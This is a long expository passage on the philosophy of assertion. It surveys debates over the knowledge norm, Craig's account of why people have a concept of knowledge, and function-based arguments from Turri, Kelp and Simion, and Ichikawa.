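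Simion and Kelp replied in 2020 that philosophers disagree only about the general principle, while speakers agree about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Pagin co-wrote, answers that philosophers also disagree about the cases, such as whether the owner of the stolen cat broke a rule but had an excuse. Ordinary speakers may agree more, since most approved of Bob's claim about his friend's car. But that claim was false, so their agreement is awkward for Simion and Kelp, who defend the knowledge norm. A better reply is that people can follow rules they can't state, as English speakers do when they order adjectives. Pagin's argument is strongest against the view that speakers understand assertion by consciously knowing its norm.

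The rules of a game also have to be put in force. Moving a king and a rook isn't castling unless the players have decided to play chess, but nobody decided to adopt the knowledge norm. García-Carpintero answers with a distinction from John Rawls between the blueprint of a practice and a practice that is in force. Anyone can write rules for a new game, but they bind nobody until people adopt them. A community may adopt rules by convention or, more gradually, through social norms, usually because the practice serves some purpose.

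The distinction also helps answer Williamson's argument that constitutive rules aren't conventions. He says conventions are arbitrary and could have been different, whereas an act has its constitutive rules necessarily. But chess has its rules necessarily and is still conventional, because people could have adopted a different game.

The claim that assertion necessarily has the knowledge norm then becomes much less informative. We can define one act by the knowledge norm and another by the truth norm, and each trivially has its own norm. The interesting question is which of these acts people perform when they say that a train is late, and we can answer it only with evidence about their practice.

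### Swearing and admitting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marsili has also argued that the norm isn't special to assertion. Someone who says "I admit that I ate all your biscuits" or "I swear that I ate all your biscuits" seems to need at least as much support as someone who just says "I ate all your biscuits."

A defender can reply that admitting and swearing are ways of asserting, just as sprinting is a way of running. They would then have the knowledge norm *because* they are assertions, and each would add something of its own. Williamson, for example, thinks that swearing to something requires a stronger epistemic position than asserting it. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, disputes this and suggests that people who swear to something stake their reputation on it, which gives listeners more right to complain if it is false. Either addition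 would distinguish swearing from plain assertion, so Marsili's examples aren't decisive.

### Doing without a special norm

Herman Cappelen thinks "assertion" doesn't pick out any kind of act that people perform, because what people expect of a remark varies so much from one context to another. In his view, theories of language need only the act of saying something and norms that change with the situation. But the variation has other explanations. Simion, for example, thinks the extra caution expected in some contexts is a moral requirement. People also habitually hedge their guesses, which suggests that an unhedged statement normally has a standard of its own.

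Greenberg's scepticism is more moderate. He accepts that people make assertions and that some of them are epistemically faulty, but denies that the fault requires a sui generis norm, meaning one that doesn't derive from anything more general. Suppose a tourist asks where the station is, and a local sincerely answers, "It's round the corner." The local says this partly because of a belief about where the station is, and so is acting on that belief. And people shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs, whatever they are doing. When Theresa May called an early election in 2017 and lost her majority, people could object that she hadn't had enough evidence that she would increase it, and this would be a criticism of what she did as well as of what she believed.

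If beliefs are faulty whenever they fall short of knowledge, this general norm forbids sincerely asserting "Your ticket lost" or a Moorean sentence. If only unjustified beliefs are faulty, it is more like a justification norm. Philosophers could therefore recast nearly the whole debate as one about which beliefs are good enough to act on.

Frank Hindriks and Kent Bach had already tried to derive the knowledge norm from other norms:

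1. One must believe p only if one knows p.
2. One must assert p only if one believes p.
3. So one must assert p only if one knows p.

As Greenberg explains, Ball objected that the "must" in line 1 is epistemic while the one in line 2 is moral, so it isn't clear which kind line 3 contains. Greenberg avoids the problem by using a single norm for action. He can also accept Brown's point that a speaker may be in a good enough position to act on something but not to assert it. Eating a curry and telling an allergic guest about it are different actions, and more depends on what the speaker tells the guest.

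Greenberg's explanation doesn't cover lies, because liars don't act on a belief in what they say. He considers this an advantage. If someone hiding Jews under the floorboards tells the Nazis that nobody is there, it would be bizarre to object that the speaker doesn't *know* that nobody is there. He thinks that when lies are wrong, it is because they deceive.

Bluffing is harder for Greenberg to explain. Suppose a station clerk doesn't know which platform the 8.15 leaves from, but says "Platform 6" to get rid of a passenger. The passenger could rightly complain, "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know," even though the clerk had no belief about the platform to act on. Greenberg could say that the passenger is really complaining about the deception. But the passenger mentions the clerk's ignorance, and a special norm of assertion would explain why.

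### When may people assert something?

The formula O(Ap → Kp) says what speakers must avoid, but not when they may speak. Rosenkranz (2021), in *Problems for factive accounts of assertion*, argues that the knowledge norm becomes inconsistent once its defenders add natural principles about permission. If it isn't the case that one must refrain from asserting p, then one may assert it, so ¬O¬Ap means "one may assert p". Let ◊ mean "it is possible that", and let X □→ Y mean "if X were the case, Y would be". The standard account then has three principles:

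1. O(Ap → Kp). One must: assert p only if one knows p.
2. Kp → ((◊Ap ∧ (Ap □→ Kp)) → ¬O¬Ap). If one knows p, one may assert it, provided that one can do so and would still know p if one did.
3. ¬O¬Ap → Kp. One may assert p only if one knows p.

The proviso in principle 2 deals with sentences like "It's raining and I'm not saying that it is." A silent person could know this, but saying it would make it false. Principle 3 adds to principle 1, which forbids only the *combination* of asserting p and not knowing it. Rosenkranz argues that Williamson needs principle 3 to say that an assertion made without knowledge is itself faulty.

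Suppose a passenger says the 8.15 is late when it is on time. (Rosenkranz's own example is Rudy Giuliani's claim of widespread voter fraud.) Let q be "the 8.15 is late". Then AAq means that the passenger asserts that they are asserting q.

4. KAq. The passenger knows that they are asserting q.
5. ¬Kq. They don't know q, because it is false.
6. ¬O¬AAq, from 2 and 4. They may say that they are asserting q, since they easily could and would still know it.
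7. O¬Aq, from 3 and 5. They must not assert q.
8. O¬KAq, from 7. Knowing that one is asserting q requires asserting it, so if the passenger does as they must, they won't know that they are asserting q.
9. ¬O¬(AAq ∧ ¬KAq), from 6 and 8. Whatever one may do is compatible with everything that must be so. The passenger may therefore say that they are asserting q without knowing that they are.

Line 9 contradicts principle 1, which forbids asserting anything without knowing it. The passenger may report the false assertion, but if they behaved properly there would be none to report. Line 8 works because knowledge is factive, so a similar argument applies to the truth norm. It doesn't apply to a justification norm, because people can have good reason to believe they are asserting something when they aren't.

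Rosenkranz's argument doesn't show which principle is wrong. A defender who drops principle 2 has to explain why the passenger isn't allowed to report something they plainly know, and it is hard to see how. Dropping principle 3 leaves Williamson's original formula intact. The passenger has still broken the rule by asserting q without knowing it, but it no longer follows that they were forbidden to assert q.

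A defender can't recover principle 3 by treating the passenger's ignorance as settled, because the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. A bartender can't change a customer's age, so if the customer is a minor, a ban on serving minors becomes a ban on serving that customer. Similarly, if the passenger can't help being ignorant, principle 1 becomes a ban on asserting q. But then the passenger's knowledge that they are asserting q is settled too, and so is the assertion. The same reasoning would therefore yield OAq, which contradicts line 7.

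Williamson has since proposed a way to keep versions of all three principles by judging permission separately for each claim. This blocks line 9. The passenger may report the false assertion because they comply with the norm as far as that report is concerned, even though they violate it by asserting q.

Rosenkranz objects with roughly this case. A boaster knows that whenever anyone mentions marathons, he will falsely claim to have won one. On Williamson's proposal, he may therefore say so. But in saying so he mentions marathons, so if what he says is true, he will go on to make the false claim. Rosenkranz thinks a factive norm that lets him say it must also let him say it *truly*, and he can't do that without also making a forbidden assertion.

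This seems less damaging than the original contradiction. A thief who says "I'm stealing this bicycle" makes a good assertion, and being permitted to say it doesn't permit him to steal. Rosenkranz would answer that the theft is happening anyway, whereas the boaster could prevent the false claim by keeping quiet. That gives the boaster a good reason to do so, but it doesn't obviously make his remark a bad assertion.

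A defender could also set permission aside and, like Mehta, treat knowledge as a standard for successful assertion. Rosenkranz would rather replace the norm with a non-factive one, on which you may assert p only if you are not in a position to know that you don't know p. Like Smithies's norm, this forbids "Your ticket lost" and Moorean sentences but permits the cat owner's honest answer.

### The knowledge norm without the definition

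Most of the evidence for the knowledge norm doesn't depend on whether the norm defines assertion. Moorean sentences, lottery cases and challenges like "You don't know that!" bear on whether people must know what they assert. A norm could apply to all assertions without defining assertion, just as a rule can apply to all drivers without defining driving. Kelp and Simion reject the claim that the norm defines assertion but still defend the norm. DeRose's argument for contextualism requires only that knowledge be the standard for proper assertion, so it doesn't depend on that claim either.

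If defenders of the knowledge norm don't define assertion by that norm, however, they can't dismiss a counterexample, such as the game show contestant's guess, just by saying that any act with a laxer standard isn't assertion.

They also can't assume that evidence for a rival norm is evidence against their own. If assertion can have several norms, people may ask "Are you sure?" because speakers should be sure of what they say, and "Do you know that?" because they should also know it. The cat owner's honest answer might satisfy one norm and break another, so people who disagree about whether she spoke properly could both be right.

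## Why we have a concept of knowledge

Few people could follow Jonathan Bennett's advice to do without the concept of knowledge. Hannon notes in *The Importance of Knowledge Ascriptions* that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English and the first verb for thinking that children learn. The linguist Cliff Goddard argues that every language has an exact equivalent, though others dispute this. People presumably use the word so much because it is useful to them, and some philosophers think that its usefulness also explains the knowledge norm.

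### Starting from a need

The approach comes from Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Philosophers who try to define knowledge usually look for conditions that fit examples. Craig instead guesses what purpose the concept serves for people, works out what a concept with that purpose would be like, and compares the result with how people use "know". If the imagined concept applied to very different people from those we call knowers, the guess would probably be wrong.

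Craig makes this guess by imagining a small community without the concept and asking why its members would introduce it. Thomas Hobbes similarly imagined life without a government to understand what governments are for. Neither story has to be historically true. Reynolds, in *Knowledge as Acceptable Testimony*, points out that we can show that kidneys serve to remove toxins from the blood by describing people whose kidneys have failed, without supposing there was ever a first kidney. Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, compare Craig's story to a scientific model, which can be useful even though it leaves out or distorts a great deal.

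### From good informants to knowledge

People need true beliefs about their surroundings, and they can't find everything out for themselves. In one of Craig's examples, Mabel is in a cave and Fred is up a tree, where he can see whether a tiger is coming. Mabel needs a way to pick out people like Fred. She has to rely on something she can observe that usually goes with being right, such as being up a tree, because if she could check whether they were right, she wouldn't need them.

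Kelp (2013), in *A Practical Explication of the Knowledge Rule of Informative Speech Acts*, lists the features that Craig thinks an enquirer wants in an informant:

1. The informant tells her the truth on the question.
2. She will believe what the informant tells her.
3. The informant is as likely to be right as her concerns require.
4. She can recognise that the informant is likely enough to be right.
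5. The two of them can communicate.
6. She can reach the informant here and now.

A concept that applied to people with these features would be a simple ancestor of the concept of knowledge. Martin Kusch calls it protoknowledge.

It differs from our concept because some people know things but are useless as informants. Luigi saw where the killer buried the body, but he won't tell anyone. Craig explains the difference by a process he calls objectivisation, in which the concept gradually stops depending on any one enquirer's situation. Suppose that Mabel's group includes scouts who can find informants, and interpreters who can talk to them. The group then benefits from counting someone as a good informant even if Mabel could never have found or understood that person herself, so features 4 to 6 become less important.

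Feature 3 becomes stricter. If a scout is asking on behalf of a chief, neither the scout nor the informant may realise how much depends on the answer. People also recommend informants to strangers, whose needs they can't foresee. It is safest to recommend only people who are very likely to be right, so that they will suit even the most demanding enquirer. This leads to the idea of someone who is a good informant whatever the enquirer's circumstances, and Craig identifies this person with the knower.

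In *What's the point of knowledge?*, Hannon builds a general approach to epistemology on this idea. He stresses that people benefit from pooling information before they have any use for it. Someone who says "Fred knows" certifies Fred's information for the whole community.

The strict standard creates a difficulty, since hardly anyone is likely enough to be right for *every* possible purpose. Craig thinks this is why scepticism about knowledge is so hard to answer. *“Knowledge First” and Its Limits* (Lossau 2022) describes two competing demands on the standard, which must be strict enough for people to rely on in almost any situation but lenient enough for plenty of information to meet it. Hannon proposes a standard that suits most people's decisions but not all of them. For example, a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove should still check the notes first. On this view, the sufficiency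 claim is at best a good rule of thumb.

Other philosophers have used Craig's story to support contextualism, because different enquirers need different informants. But Kusch and McKenna point out that contextualism would make it harder to pass information on. Someone who heard that Isla knows the bank is open would also have to find out which standard the speaker was using.

### Adding a rule for speakers

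Craig's story is about choosing whom to ask, and doesn't say that people should assert only what they know. Kelp extends it to the answers that informants give, roughly as follows:

1. An enquirer will be dissatisfied with an answer if it is false, unconvincing or unintelligible, or if the informant is less likely to be right than her concerns require.
2. So she will be dissatisfied with an answer from anyone who lacks protoknowledge.
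3. As communities grow, people judge answers, like informants, by a standard that doesn't depend on one enquirer.
4. For informants, that standard is knowledge, so a good answer has to come from someone who knows.
5. People ought to give only good answers.

The conclusion covers what Kelp calls informative speech acts, such as telling and disclosing, which aim to give the hearer an outright true belief. Kelp can therefore set aside Captain Aubrey's prediction about the French ships, arguing that predictions don't express outright belief. Kelp accepts that if predictions are assertions, as Matthew Weiner thinks, the argument doesn't cover assertion in general.

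The argument is weakest where it moves from the enquirer's dissatisfaction to a rule for the speaker. If the owner tells a friend that the cat is at home when thieves have just taken it, the friend doesn't get the truth he wanted. But he can regret this without thinking that she ought not to have said it. It was also hard to separate what was useful from what a rule required in the surveys about Maria's watch. Kelp calls line 5 uncontroversial because its "ought" concerns only what is appropriate in a speech act. But critics of the knowledge norm could reply that an answer can be appropriate and still disappoint the person who asked.

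Reynolds starts with rules for speakers, so he doesn't need this step. Kusch (2017), in a review of *Knowledge as Acceptable Testimony*, retells the main example, in which Hannah sometimes needs to find out whether there are wild onions at a place an hour's walk away. On Craig's account, she would have to keep track of which members of her tribe are good informants. Reynolds thinks it is more efficient for speakers to check themselves. People learn to do this because others approve of helpful testimony and disapprove of the rest.

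The rules they learn are detailed and local. For example, people are allowed to say what is growing in the onion patch if they visited it recently, but not if they were last there months ago. Today they can旋 state the time after glancing at a phone, whereas a thousand years ago they might have had to look at the sun. Reynolds compares the general rule to "Dress appropriately", which people follow by obeying more specific rules that change with the occasion and the century.

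The tribe eventually invents a word, "gnowledge", for the position of people whose testimony is likely to be helpful. Reynolds argues that gnowledge closely resembles knowledge. For example, it is factive and normally involves belief. Calling someone a knower would then serve to mark and encourage acceptable testimony. On this view, we can learn something about what knowledge is from the rule that people should tell others only what they know, whereas Williamson used a similar rule to say what assertion is.

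### Knowledge as a shared standard

Lossau argues in *Knowledge as a Social Kind* that knowledge itself is an implicitly agreed standard of quality for the information people share and store. It resembles money. A shoemaker won't accept a hundred loaves for a pair of shoes, and a baker can't save loaves for next year, but money solves both problems. Likewise, if information meets a common standard, people can pass it on without asking what it is for, and remember it without remembering where it came from.

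The standard has to be fairly high. If it were low, a safety inspector at a nuclear power station couldn't rely on most of what other people said and would have to recall whether each piece of information came from a textbook or from gossip. Exceptions are possible, just as a hospital may need purer water for some patients without rejecting the general standard for drinking water.

If knowledge is whatever standard people have agreed on for sharing information, then the knowledge norm follows, because anyone who shares information that falls short of that standard breaks the agreement. The cat owner is like a customer who unknowingly pays with a forged banknote. She isn't to blame, but she should correct what she said, just as the customer should pay again.

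The derivation is quick because the norm is already part of what Lossau means by "knowledge". It doesn't show that people's standard for sharing information is what they *ordinarily* call knowledge. Suppose people allow a speaker to tell others the time after reading a clock that, unknown to the speaker, has stopped, but deny that the speaker knows the time. Then their standard isn't knowledge in the ordinary sense. Lossau finds it plausible that the ordinary concept matches the standard, but allows that they could differ. We would still need the evidence about particular cases to find out whether they do.

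### Knowing when to stop looking

In 2011 Kelp proposed a different purpose for the concept, and Klemens Kappel and Patrick Rysiew made similar proposals. Hannon sets out their reasoning. People need the truth, and they have to enquire to get it. Enquiry takes time and effort and has no natural end, because there is always another possibility to rule out. Someone who wants to make sure that the cat isn't in the kitchen can look under the table, behind the door and in every drawer, and can even wonder whether the search is a dream. People need a way to say that they have looked enough, and they can do this by saying "I know she isn't in there".

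This proposal explains more easily why people think about their own knowledge. A castaway has no informants to choose between, but still has to decide when to stop testing whether some berries are safe. Hannon doesn't think we have to choose between the two proposals, because finding a good informant is a common way of settling a question. Kusch and McKenna suggest that the two purposes may be separate, like the blade and the saw of a Swiss Army knife. They suggest on Craig's behalf that if one is more basic, it is picking out informants. People can stop enquiring without a word for it, but they can't recommend an informant to others without some kind of label. Kusch and McKenna admit that this argument may not convince everyone.

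Cases like the surgeon's are a problem for the proposal, because she knows which kidney to remove and should still check. This seems strange because, as the chapter *Inquiry* explains, someone who knows p could settle whether p by reasoning "p, therefore p". *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* raises the related worry that, if knowledge is the aim of enquiry, people who already know the answer seem entitled to turn down new evidence, since misleading evidence could make them lose their knowledge. Even so, Willard-Kyle reports in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* that a growing number of philosophers accept that people shouldn't enquire into a question whose answer they know. To explain why the concept of knowledge is useful, Hannon needs only the weaker claim that knowledge *normally* makes further enquiry unnecessary.

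This view gives the knowledge norm only indirect support. If listeners treat a flat answer as settling the question, speakers should give one only when the question is settled. But a person who has read a stopped clock also has good reason to stop looking for the time, even though they don't know it. To get the knowledge norm, we have to add that only knowledge really settles a question. Alan Millar defends a view of this kind in *The Value of Knowledge* (Millar and Kvanvig 2011). He holds that enquiry fully achieves its aim only when people know the answer and also know *how* they know it, since otherwise they can't vouch for it. As a rule for speakers, this would demand more than the knowledge norm.

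### Would reliable true belief be enough?

Williamson objects that Craig starts from people's need for true beliefs, as though this were more basic than their need for knowledge. Kusch and McKenna reply that the objection is only as strong as Williamson's wider claim that knowledge comes first. Craig's starting point also has the advantage that even philosophers who see no special value in knowledge accept it. But starting there makes it harder to explain why people ended up with a concept of *knowledge*, since Mabel might need only the concept of someone who is reliable and right.

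Someone who reads a stopped clock at 4.35, when it happens to be right, gives a true answer, and people who read public clocks are usually right. According to Kusch and McKenna, a concept as simple as protoknowledge doesn't exclude luck. Luck becomes a problem only after objectivisation, because a very demanding enquirer won't accept an informant who is right by accident. Even though she got the truth, she could object to anyone who recommended this informant while aware that the clock had stopped, because the informant would have said "4.35" whatever the time was.

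The lottery problem has a similar solution. A neighbour deciding whether to throw the ticket away should ask someone who has seen the winning number, not someone who relies on the odds. Someone relying on the odds would say the ticket had lost even if it had won, however rarely that happens. Craig's story therefore gives people a reason to want more from an informant than a high rate of success.

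But the standard it supports is weaker than knowledge. Any standard that people can meet leaves some chance of error, so we can imagine a case in which an informant meets the standard, something goes wrong, and luck makes the answer true anyway. The informant is right but doesn't know. Craig thinks his approach explains why every proposed definition of knowledge has counterexamples. If so, it still doesn't explain why people refuse to say "know" in such rare cases, since they seem to gain very little by refusing.

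### Knowers and informants who don't match

Luigi isn't the only knower who is no use as an informant. Kusch and McKenna discuss two examples from Mikkel Gerken. Someone might say that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth goes round the Sun, without recommending him as a source. In the other example, Sally has often told Samson that she hates coffee. When he tells her that there is coffee in the pot, she might answer, "I know there's coffee in the pot," but she isn't offering him information. Hilary Kornblith adds that animals know things without ever picking out informants.

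Craig answers that a concept can exist because it meets a need, even if people also use it when they don't have that need. Kusch and McKenna compare the concept to a screwdriver, which can also serve as a hammer. This is a fair answer, but it makes Craig's story less useful as evidence for a norm, because the more freely people have extended the concept, the less we can infer from its original purpose about the standards they apply now.

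Stella, the creationist teacher, presents the opposite problem, because she is a good informant about human evolution but doesn't seem to know what she teaches. Kelp's first reply relies on Jonathan Adler's view that anyone fully aware that their evidence for a conclusion is adequate already believes it. The second is that Stella knows without believing. In Craig's story, belief matters mainly because people who lack it seldom speak confidently enough to convince others. Stella can be confident because she is aware of the evidence, and her pupils trust her because she is a biology teacher.

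The second reply would mean that Stella satisfies the knowledge norm after all. But defenders of the norm usually explain why "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd by assuming that knowing implies believing. If Stella can know without believing, they need a new explanation.

### Does the explanation run in a circle?

The knowledge norm seems to explain why people need the concept of knowledge, and the concept seems to explain why there is such a norm. If neither could exist without the other, these explanations would be circular. There are two ways to avoid this.

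In Craig's and Kelp's accounts, the concept of knowledge comes before the norm of assertion. People first learn to pick out good informants, and later they expect speakers to be good informants. This order works only if we can describe the original need without mentioning knowledge. According to Kusch, Reynolds shows that Craig's description does mention it, because members of Craig's tribe already say things like "I saw that p", which implies that they know p. Reynolds corrects the mistake by treating these remarks as reports of how things seemed. The order also depends on people sharing information before any norm requires them to do so honestly and carefully. Bernard Williams objected that we can't take this cooperation for granted. Finding things out takes time and effort, and selfish people would rather use other people's information than contribute their own.

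Reynolds puts the norm before the concept of knowledge, which grows out of the standards people apply when they approve or disapprove of testimony. This assumes that people can apply those standards without already having the concept, which is plausible for a rule like "Don't say what is growing there unless you have been there recently." It is less clear that such rules would lead to the concept of knowledge rather than that of justified belief. If deer ate the onions this morning, someone who saw the onions yesterday and says they are there may have followed the rule, but doesn't know that they are there. Reynolds writes that people disapprove when speakers didn't know and *should have realised* that they didn't. We would expect the same reaction under Smithies's norm, which requires only good reason to think that one is in a position to know.

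The concept and the norm could also have developed together. A crude way of picking out informants could have supported a crude rule for speakers, which could then have given people a reason to refine the concept. Each stage would depend only on earlier ones, so this history isn't circular. But it would still be circular to support the norm with Craig's story and then cite the norm as evidence for that story. Kelp openly assumes that Craig is right, so his argument is no stronger than the independent evidence for Craig's story.

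Philosophers who treat knowledge as basic may doubt that any such story is possible, because Craig builds the concept out of simpler ones. Matthieu Queloz argues that the two views are compatible. We can explain why people have a concept without defining it. For example, people may need the concept of red to find ripe fruit, whether or not anyone can define "red".

### Gerken's doubts about everyday talk

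Much of the independent evidence comes from how people mention knowledge when they judge what others say and do. Gerken doubts that we can infer norms from this talk. Hannon explains Gerken's thesis of "normal coincidence", on which knowledge *normally* requires the same amount of support that people need in order to act. Saying that someone "knows" is therefore a convenient way to say that their support is good enough. In unusual cases people may need more than knowledge, like the surgeon, or less, as in Gettier cases. They may still mention knowledge then because they learned the word so early that they apply it too widely. Gerken's argument is about action, and Hannon extends it to assertion.

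Hannon also reports examples from Jessica Brown and Baron Reed in which people appeal to standards other than knowledge. Someone can object, "You shouldn't have left so late, because you weren't certain the trains were running." A person who arranged a disastrous blind date can plead, "I had every reason to believe that her divorce was final." The second remark sounds like an excuse, which defenders of the knowledge norm would expect, but the first is harder for them to explain.

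Normal coincidence fits Craig's story well, because a practical need is more likely to produce a rule of thumb than a rule without exceptions. It can also explain why people so often object "You don't know that!" But it less easily explains why Moorean sentences sound absurd. If less than knowledge is sometimes enough for an assertion, speakers should sometimes be able to assert something while admitting that they don't know it. Even when it is fine to shout "That is your train" to a friend in a hurry, though, "That is your train and I don't know that it is" still sounds absurd. Gerken could attribute this to habit, but he would have to explain why people make no exception even when everyone can see that the situation is unusual.

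## What assertion is for

Williamson thinks it is pointless to ask why assertion has the knowledge norm, since on his view an act without that norm wouldn't be assertion. Philosophers who accept the norm but don't think it defines assertion still need to explain why assertion has it, and several have looked for the explanation in what assertion does for people. They start with the act of telling people things, rather than with Craig's enquirer choosing whom to ask, and try to derive a rule for speakers from the purpose of that act.

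### "Just so you know"

Turri, in *The Point of Assertion is to Transmit Knowledge*, gives the shortest argument. The point of assertion is to transmit knowledge, and nobody can transmit knowledge they don't have, so people should assert only what they know.

The evidence comes from the phrases people put in front of assertions. "Just so you know, the lecture starts at three" sounds natural. "Just so you believe this, the lecture starts at three" sounds odd, and "Just so it's true, the lecture starts at three" is absurd. Turri compares these openings to the first half of "If someone gets hurt, there's a first-aid kit in the closet". The kit is there whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the speaker uses the "if" clause to explain when the information would matter. Similarly, the speaker uses "just so you know" to explain why they are mentioning the lecture.

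Turri tested the pattern on 70 people. Some read about Sally, who needs to tell her husband Jeff that guests are arriving at noon, and others read about Jeff asking her whether they are. In both versions, participants most often chose the opening with "know" as the most natural. They also found "aware" natural, but not "believe", "evidence" or "true". On a scale from 1 to 7, "Just so you're certain" averaged 2.83 when Sally was telling Jeff, but "Just so I'm certain" averaged 5.26 when Jeff was asking. Turri suggests that people may ask questions partly to become certain, even if the point of answering is to pass on knowledge.

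Some replies to assertions fit this account too. As Turri points out, someone who says "I already know that" is complaining that the assertion was useless, not challenging the speaker's authority. "I don't believe you" means that the assertion didn't work.

This is fair evidence that people usually want knowledge from assertions, but it doesn't clearly show that they want knowledge rather than just true belief. "Just so you know" might mean only "so you have the right information". The rival openings may also sound odd for other reasons. For example, a speaker who says "just so you believe this" seems to care more about being believed than about being right.

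The step from the point of assertion to the norm is weaker. Stella's pupils can come to know from her lesson that humans evolved, although on the usual view of knowledge she doesn't know it herself. If the point is for hearers to gain knowledge, it is unclear why the speaker must always have it first. Turri wants a stricter rule, on which an assertion should *express* the speaker's knowledge. Suppose a man knows that his rival has failed an exam and blurts it out purely to hurt him. On Turri's view, the assertion is faulty if it expresses the man's spite and not his knowledge. But the rival may still learn that he has failed, so the aim of passing on knowledge doesn't seem to support the stricter rule.

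### A function like the heart's

In *Sharing Knowledge*, Kelp and Simion give a more careful argument from assertion's purpose to its norm, which Kelp first proposed in *Assertion: A Function First Account* (2018). They borrow an idea of function from the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Hearts still exist partly because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, while the noise didn't help them survive.

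Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, quotes the main principles of the account. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An effect is a function of a practice if the practice had that effect in the past, the effect benefited people, and the benefit helps to explain why the practice still exists.
2. Assertions have given hearers knowledge, hearers have benefited from it, and this helps to explain why people still make assertions.
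3. So giving hearers knowledge is a function of assertion.
4. An assertion is good if and only if it is disposed to give hearers knowledge by working normally in normal conditions.
5. It matters that assertions do this reliably, some ways of making them are more reliable than others, and speakers dislike criticism. So it makes sense to have a rule that makes assertions more reliable.
6. Hearers seldom gain knowledge from speakers who lack it. So it makes sense to require speakers to know what they assert.

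The comparison with the heart helps to explain line 4. If a surgeon puts a healthy heart in a vat and connects it to pipes full of orange juice, it pumps no blood, but nothing is wrong with the heart. Similarly, "The 8.15 is late" can be a perfectly good assertion even if the passenger is wearing headphones and doesn't hear it. The comparison doesn't extend to line 5, because a heart can't respond to criticism, whereas people who dislike criticism have a reason to follow rules.

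Lines 4 and 6 sometimes conflict. Stella's lesson is disposed to give her pupils knowledge, so it is a good assertion, but it breaks the rule. Kelp and Simion can accept this because they regard such cases as rare exceptions. A rule with such exceptions can still be worth having, like a speed limit that forbids some safe driving.

### Would true belief do as well?

Peter Graham and Ruth Millikan hold that the function of assertion is to give hearers *true beliefs*. Kelp and Simion present their view as a stronger alternative, but Ichikawa objects that line 1 lets a practice have many functions. Assertions have benefited hearers by giving them true beliefs, and this benefit also helps to explain why people still make assertions. Assertions have also built social ties and got people to act together, and these benefits help to explain the practice in the same way.

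If assertion has several functions, line 4 faces a problem, which Ichikawa illustrates with a warm but unflattering sweater. Suppose sweaters have two functions, keeping people warm and making them look good, and a sweater is good if and only if it can fulfil its function. Then this one both is and isn't a good sweater. Kelp and Simion say in a footnote that they simply assume assertion has only one epistemic function.

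One possible reply is that the heart's function is to pump blood, not merely to pump, because pumping anything else would have been no use. Perhaps the function of assertion is similarly to give people knowledge, not merely true belief. But a heart that pumped orange juice would kill its owner, whereas a true belief that falls short of knowledge is often just as useful as knowledge. If someone reads a stopped clock at 4.35, when it happens to be right, and tells a friend the time, the friend will still catch the 4.40 train.

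Knowledge does have a long-term advantage. Ten minutes later the stopped clock still shows 4.35, and anyone who relies on it again will be wrong. Hearers therefore do better with reliable sources than with lucky ones. But speakers with good reasons for what they say mostly have reliable sources, so a practice that gave hearers justified true beliefs would have nearly the same advantage.

Suppose that out of every thousand assertions that hearers believe, 950 give them knowledge, 45 are false, and 5 give them beliefs that are justified but true only by luck. Hearers then get the truth 955 times, which would explain why people keep making assertions, but the five lucky cases add little to that explanation. So the history of assertion gives little reason to choose between knowledge and justified true belief as its function.

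The purpose of assertion gives no clearer reason to choose between the corresponding rules. In one imaginary town, people must know what they assert, and in another, they must have good reason to think they know it. Speakers in both towns can only go by their evidence, so if they try equally hard to follow their rules, they will say the same things and make the same mistakes, such as giving the wrong time because a clock has stopped. Hearers in both towns will therefore be equally well informed.

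The rules might have different effects if the first town penalised speakers for bad luck, just as some laws hold food companies liable for contaminated food however careful they were. The threat of a penalty might make speakers more cautious, or it might just make them say less. But real communities are usually like the second town in not penalising speakers for bad luck. The friend doesn't blame the cat owner, and in Pozzi and Mazzarella's study, speakers who were wrong despite good evidence kept their credibility.

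Schiller (2025), in *Directing Thought*, proposes that the function of assertion is to signal that others can rely on the speaker to act as though something is true, and to make hearers reliable in the same way. On this view, passing on information is a side effect. If a colleague says "The meeting room is free at three", everyone can plan on it. Colleagues would soon stop planning on such remarks if they were often false, so this function also gives speakers a reason to be careful, though not obviously a reason to meet a standard as specific as knowledge.

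### From the function to a rule

Even if the function of assertion is to give hearers knowledge, Ichikawa doubts that it favours the knowledge norm over other rules. Ichikawa takes reliability to be the proportion of successes:

reliability = assertions that give hearers knowledge of what the speaker asserts / all assertions.

The knowledge norm improves this figure by discouraging assertions that are unlikely to succeed. But an assertion also fails if the hearers already know what they're told or don't believe it. So the function equally supports rules against telling people what they already know and against saying things that won't convince anyone. It may also support rules that require people to speak, such as "Assert p if you know p and your audience doesn't."

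Kelp and Simion have a further argument for the knowledge norm. If one listener objects "You don't know that!", other listeners will probably not believe the speaker, which saves them from beliefs that aren't knowledge. Ichikawa replies that this doesn't improve the reliability of assertion, because the speaker has still made an unsuccessful assertion. It improves a different proportion:

assertions that give hearers knowledge / assertions that give hearers a belief.

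Ichikawa calls this second figure a distraction, but it may be the more useful one for Kelp and Simion. Suppose that out of 100 assertions, 60 give hearers knowledge. In another 15, the speakers don't know what they assert but convince their hearers anyway. In 15 more, the hearers already know what they are told, and in the last 10, the speakers know but nobody believes them. The table shows, for each rule, what would happen if everyone followed it.

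| Rule | Share of all assertions that give knowledge | Share of assertions producing belief that give knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 80% |
| Assert only what you know | 71% | 100% |
| Assert only what your audience doesn't already know | 71% | 80% |
| Assert only what your audience will come to believe as a result | 80% | 80% |

On the first measure, the knowledge norm does no better than one of its rivals and worse than the other. On the second, it is the only rule that helps. Hearers have good reason to care more about the second, because a claim they ignore or already know wastes a little of their time, but a false claim they believe can send them to the wrong platform.

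This answers part of Ichikawa's objection, but not the part about justification. Speakers can't tell when they are unlucky, so even people who tried to follow the knowledge norm wouldn't reach 100%. A rule requiring good reason to think that one knows would bring them just as close to that.

Seal (2026) objects that some assertions are epistemically impermissible *because* they would give hearers knowledge. People sometimes have to keep each other ignorant of one thing to find out another. For example, if a doctor in a drug trial tells a patient "You're taking the placebo", the patient learns something true, but the trial may no longer show whether the drug works.

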